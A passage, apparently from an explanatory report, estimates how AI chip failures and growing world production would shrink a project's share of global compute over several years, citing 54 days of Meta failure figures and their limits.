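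The formula assumes that old chips fail no more often than new ones. Meta's figures cover only 54 days, so they can't show what happens in the fifth year, when fans, power supplies and connections also wear out. The true losses could start low and then rise steeply. Running the chips more slowly and keeping them cooler might reduce failures, but training would take longer.

Over the first few years, though, new production would reduce the project's share of the world's stock more than breakage would. At today's rate, the growth of that stock alone would cut the project's share to about 9% of its original size in two years. Adding the worst failure rate in the table would lower it only to between 6% and 7%.
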